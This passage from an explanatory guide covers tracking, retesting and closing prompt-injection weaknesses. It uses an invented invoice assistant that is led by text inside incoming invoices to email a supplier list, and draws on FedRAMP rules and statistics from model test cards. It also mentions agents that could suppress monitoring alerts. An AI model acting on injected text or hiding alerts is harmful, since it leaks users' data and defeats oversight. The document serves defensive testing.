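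The complaint also uses OpenAI's own publications. Boone reports that the attorney general cited an October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. The disclosure came after the July attack, so it cannot by itself show what OpenAI foresaw at the time, but it could support an argument that the danger continues. Other developers may conclude that publishing candid research gives opponents material for a lawsuit.

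This could discourage testing, because a company that never measures its failure rate has no damaging figure to hand over. But claiming ignorance is a poor defence when the weakness is as well known as prompt injection. In negligence cases, courts also consider what a careful developer would have found out, and they could treat the absence of tests as carelessness. Once the Cyber Resilience Act's product rules apply, failing to test a product the Act covers will itself be illegal. Companies are probably most tempted to avoid tests that give precise results about one product, because a general warning reveals less about what the product's maker knew.

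The law gives some protection to companies that report or fix vulnerabilities. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, notifying the authorities does not in itself increase a company's liability, although the facts it reports may still support a claim. American federal courts do not admit a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, but they may still admit the test that led to the repair. Legislators could extend such protection to prompt, good-faith testing without excusing companies that fail to act on the results.

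A test record is most damaging when it shows that a company knew of a danger and did nothing. The invoice company should therefore note, beside each failure rate, which precautions it considered, what each would have cost, when it adopted the ones it chose, and why it rejected the others.

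## Retesting, tracking and closing the entry

An internal register helps the invoice company track the weakness as the product and the attacks on it change. Each entry has an owner, an expiry date and a list of events that require a new test. The entry below continues the invented invoice example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and surface | Invoice Assistant, hosted service; text inside incoming invoices |
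| Baseline | List sent in 6 of 50 runs (12%), before the recipient check |
| Test version | Invoice test 1.0: one fixed attack text, 50 separate runs |
| Latest result | 20 November 2026: model tried to send the list in 5 of 50 runs; recipient check blocked all 5 |
| Models that may answer | Release of 3 November 2026; the provider's older model, for requests its filters flag |
| Current safeguards | Incoming-text filter 4.1; recipient check |
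| Owner | Head of product |
| Accepted; expires | 24 November 2026; 20 February 2027 |
| Retest triggers | New model, tool, permission or attack type; changed safeguard; any confirmed attack |
| Evidence of exploitation | None in outgoing email logs from 1 September to 20 November 2026; earlier logs deleted |
| Status | Reduced and accepted |

Staff should record where they looked for exploitation, because "none found" means little if nobody searched or the logs no longer exist. Any email that the recipient check blocks could be an attack, so someone has to review the blocked emails too.

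The acceptance expires on the day the next test is due, so the owner cannot keep relying on an old result. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a similar rule, under which permission to run an AI system may not outlast the evidence behind it. Nobody has tested whether that proposal improves decisions, but the expiry rule used here takes little effort and gives the owner a reason to retest.

### How the US government tracks unfixed weaknesses

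FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, long required providers to keep a similar register, called a plan of action and milestones. FedRAMP's *Plan of Action and Milestones (POA&M)* gave providers 30 days from discovery to remedy critical and high risks, 90 days for moderate ones and 180 days for low ones.

If a vulnerability needed a fix that only a vendor could make and the vendor had yet to make it, the provider recorded a "vendor dependency". The provider had to keep the entry open, ask the vendor about progress at least once a month and reduce a high risk to moderate within 30 days by other means. If nobody could fix the vulnerability, or the vendor did not intend to, the provider could request an "operational requirement". FedRAMP would not approve such a request for a high risk, and approved entries stayed open for periodic reassessment. The invoice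 company rents its model, so the model's tendency to follow injected text would have been a vendor dependency if the model's maker was working on a fix, and an operational requirement if the maker was not.

FedRAMP (2025) called these plans "expensive and confusing", and in June 2026 it reduced the old guidance to reference material. Its new rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026. Providers that do not follow them can keep their certification under a corrective action plan until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP (2026) will revoke it.

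The new deadlines suit prompt injection better because a provider can meet them without a complete fix. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) recommends that providers reduce a vulnerability's potential impact within 12 hours to 192 days, depending on how serious and exploitable it is, whether an attacker can reach it from the internet, and the assurance level of the service's certification.

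FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) requires providers to label a vulnerability "accepted" if they have not fully mitigated or remedied it within 192 days of evaluating it, or if they know they will not. If the invoice company sold a certified service and had evaluated its weakness on 20 November 2026, the period would end on 31 May 2027.

Accepted vulnerabilities receive less attention than vendor dependencies did. The provider must explain why it accepted the vulnerability, but the eight required items do not include an owner or an expiry date. FedRAMP advises that agencies generally need to review an accepted vulnerability only when the provider adds it, or when a change in the agency's use or authorisation leads to a new risk assessment. The discovery of a stronger attack would not normally trigger a review. Agencies should still keep their own plans of action where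 relevant, and can add an owner and an expiry date there.

### What should trigger a retest

Srivastava bases the response to a change on its size and on how much the old result depends on the changed part. If a result depends critically on the model, a patch calls for a review, a minor update calls for a retest and a major update makes the result invalid. If the dependence is only peripheral, even a major update calls for at most a review. Srivastava offers these as illustrative defaults and acknowledges that they do not account for many small patches adding up, so a company should also limit the number of patches it allows between tests.

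| Event | Why the old result may not apply | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New model | It may be easier or harder to hijack | The full set of attacks, on every model that may answer |
| New tool or permission | A hijacked agent can cause new kinds of harm | The new harm, under its own entry |
| Changed safeguard | It may miss attacks it used to catch, or send requests to another model | The whole product, with every safeguard on |
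| New attack type | The old test did not include it | The current product, even if nothing in it has changed |

A new type of attack is the easiest retest trigger to miss because the company's own release process doesn't flag it, so someone has to follow published research and incoming reports. A fixed retest date also helps, since a provider may change a hosted model without telling customers.

A changed safeguard should trigger a retest because it can change which model answers a request. For example, Anthropic's filters send some requests for Opus 5 to the older Opus 4.8, which is called model fallback. Opus 4.8's failure rate then applies to those requests, even though the customer chose Opus 5.

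If a share f of requests goes to the older model, a rough estimate of the combined failure rate is (1 − f) × the new model's rate + f × the older model's rate. In Anthropic's July browser test without safeguards, the rates were 3.70% for the new model and 31.5% for the older one, Opus 4.8. Sending one request in ten to Opus 4.8 would raise the combined rate to about 6.5%, and nearly half of the successful attacks would be on requests it answered.

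The estimate can be far from the measured rate because the requests caught by the filters are not a random sample. In Anthropic's later coding test, where Opus 4.8 answered 57% of requests, the formula gives about 4.2% from the two models' July rates, but the measured rate was 2.68%. Testers therefore need to leave fallback on and record which model answered each request.

In Anthropic's audit of harmful behaviour, Opus 5 with fallback to Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 5 alone on several measures. Anthropic still judged the combined system safer overall because Opus 4.8 is less capable and could give less help with a dangerous request. This reasoning is much weaker for prompt injection, since an agent needs little skill to email a file to a stranger.

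The share of requests handed over to Opus 4.8 can also change while the model stays the same. Opus 5 launched with the same cybersecurity restrictions as Fable 5, except that it let users look for vulnerabilities in source code. Changing that exception could affect how often Opus 4.8 answers coding requests. A customer with a coding agent should therefore treat a notice about cybersecurity filters as a reason to retest for prompt injection.

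### What a clean test proves

If each of n independent attempts has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the success rate, which is about 3/n when n is larger than about 30. If the true rate were higher than this bound, all n attempts would fail less than 5% of the time.

| Independent attempts, no successes | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
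|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 1,290 | 0.23% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

When a drug trial finds no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them. The same question applies to an AI retest in which no attack succeeds. A tester can check the grading program by running an attack that is known to work and confirming that the program detects it.

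Anthropic's clean browser test of Opus 5 made ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios. Counting scenarios gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the failure rate. Counting all 1,290 attempts gives 0.23%, but that bound holds only if the attempts were independent. Attempts at the same scenario share a setting, so if one fails, the others are more likely to fail too.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction for correlated results, which divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per scenario and ρ is the correlation between results within a scenario. With 10 attempts per scenario, 1,290 attempts are equivalent to 1,290 independent attempts if ρ is 0 and to 129 if ρ is 1.

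A clean test cannot be used to estimate ρ because every attempt had the same result. The test without safeguards gives a rough estimate. About 48 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, all in 11 of the 129 scenarios. If those 11 scenarios were equally weak, ρ would be about 0.4. The 1,290 attempts would then be equivalent to about 270 independent ones, giving an upper bound of about 1.1%. The correlation could differ with safeguards on, so 2.3% is the safer figure to record.

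The register should store counts for both scenarios and attempts. In its card for Claude 2, an early model, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. It sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. As *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* explains, readers can calculate a 95% range of 0.33% to 3.09% for prompts but cannot calculate the rate for responses, which is the rate users experience.

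All these bounds hold only for attacks and scenarios like those tested. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) examines ways to bound the chance of a type of failure that testers have not yet seen. One method counts the types that have appeared exactly once. If there are many, other types have probably not appeared yet. In the simulations, each trial drew 3,000 sessions at random from a fixed population of 4,961. Attackers instead look for whatever the tests missed, so this method is better suited to accidental failures than to prompt injection.

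A low bound on the chance that a single attempt succeeds can also hide a larger risk from repeated attempts, especially if attackers can build on partial success. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses tests of agents on dangerous tasks with several steps. In one example, an agent fails all ten tests of each of four steps. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, these results can support a claim that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts at single steps. If the agent keeps its progress, the same results support that claim for only 10 attempts.

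Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also assume that the chance of passing a step never rises above its level in the test, whatever happened earlier. That assumption would fail if an attacker learned from each blocked invoice what the filter catches.

### Statuses and the evidence for them

| Status | When it applies | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Engineers have confirmed the weakness and nothing yet reduces it, or its acceptance has expired | A record of the reproduced attack |
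| Reduced | A change has lowered the failure rate or the possible harm | The same test before and after, with a difference too large to be chance, or a direct test of the new restriction |
| Accepted | A named person has agreed to operate with the remaining risk | A signed decision with limits, an expiry date and a current test result |
| Superseded | A newer entry covers the same weakness, for example after a change of model | A link to the newer entry and, if the test changed, results from both tests on one release |
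| Closed | The route no longer exists in any version in use | Confirmation that the feature is gone, or that conventional code blocks the harmful action regardless of what the model does |

An entry can be both reduced and accepted, as in the invoice example. The recipient check justifies "reduced" there because it blocks the theft.

A company that wants to claim a low failure rate should choose the threshold before it runs the test. If it chooses afterwards, it can pick whichever claim the result supports. To claim a rate below 1%, the invoice company would need 299 independent runs without a failure.

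### Whether prompt injection can be closed

FedRAMP (2026) defines a vulnerability as fully mitigated once either the likelihood of exploitation or the potential impact is negligible, even though the vulnerability still exists.

For prompt injection, a negligible impact is much stronger evidence than a negligible likelihood, because the company can limit the impact by using conventional code to restrict what the agent can do. A stronger attacker can turn a low failure rate into a very high one, as happened with Opus 5 in coding.

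A company can therefore close particular routes. Suppose the invoice company's email service refuses any address not on the customer's approved list, and the assistant cannot edit that list. Engineers can test this by sending requests to the email service without going through the model. If the restriction holds, no wording in an invoice can get the supplier list emailed to an unapproved address, and the company can close that route. The broader entry stays open, because an attacker might control an approved supplier's mailbox or trick the assistant into filing a false amount.

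Passing every test is not enough to close an entry for prompt injection as a class, because an attacker can always write something the tests did not include. Every system has rare failures, and staff may start to ignore an entry they can never close. Those are good reasons to retest less often when little harm is possible, but closing the entry would remove the reminder to test again when a stronger attack appears.

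The company could close the whole class for one product if the product stopped reading outsiders' text or stopped using a language model to process it. It could also adopt a model that kept instructions separate from data by design. The evidence for closure would then be the design itself, as it is for a parameterised query.

### How companies lose track

An evaluator can change a test without renaming it. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic notes several times that results for older models differ from those in earlier cards because of routine updates to its evaluations. If a company records only a test's name and score, it could mistake the effect of such an update for progress. Renaming an unchanged test can also mislead by making an old failure look irrelevant. Storing a version number and a fingerprint of the test files with each result guards against both problems.

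When a new test replaces an old one, their results can't be compared reliably unless both are run on the same release. If the invoice company replaced its fixed attack text with an adaptive attacker and the measured failure rate rose from 12% to 30%, nobody could tell from those figures whether the product had become worse or the new test was harder.

Promised results can also go unpublished, so a register should give each promise an owner and a deadline. Earlier Anthropic cards included results from a live bug bounty in which participants attacked the newest model. When Anthropic published the Opus 5 card, it was still setting up that model's bounty and said it would add the results later, without giving a date.

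Owners may also renew acceptances without reading them. A manager with twenty entries to renew every 90 days could sign them all in a few minutes. For each renewal, the company can require a test result more recent than the last signature and a sentence on what has changed. It can also set the email tool to switch off when the acceptance expires, with a warning two weeks earlier so that an overlooked date does not suddenly interrupt customers' work.

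FedRAMP requires providers to treat failures in their process for finding and handling vulnerabilities as vulnerabilities themselves. It also counts an outdated description of a protection as a vulnerability. The invoice company could adopt the same rule and give each missed retest its own entry, owner and deadline.
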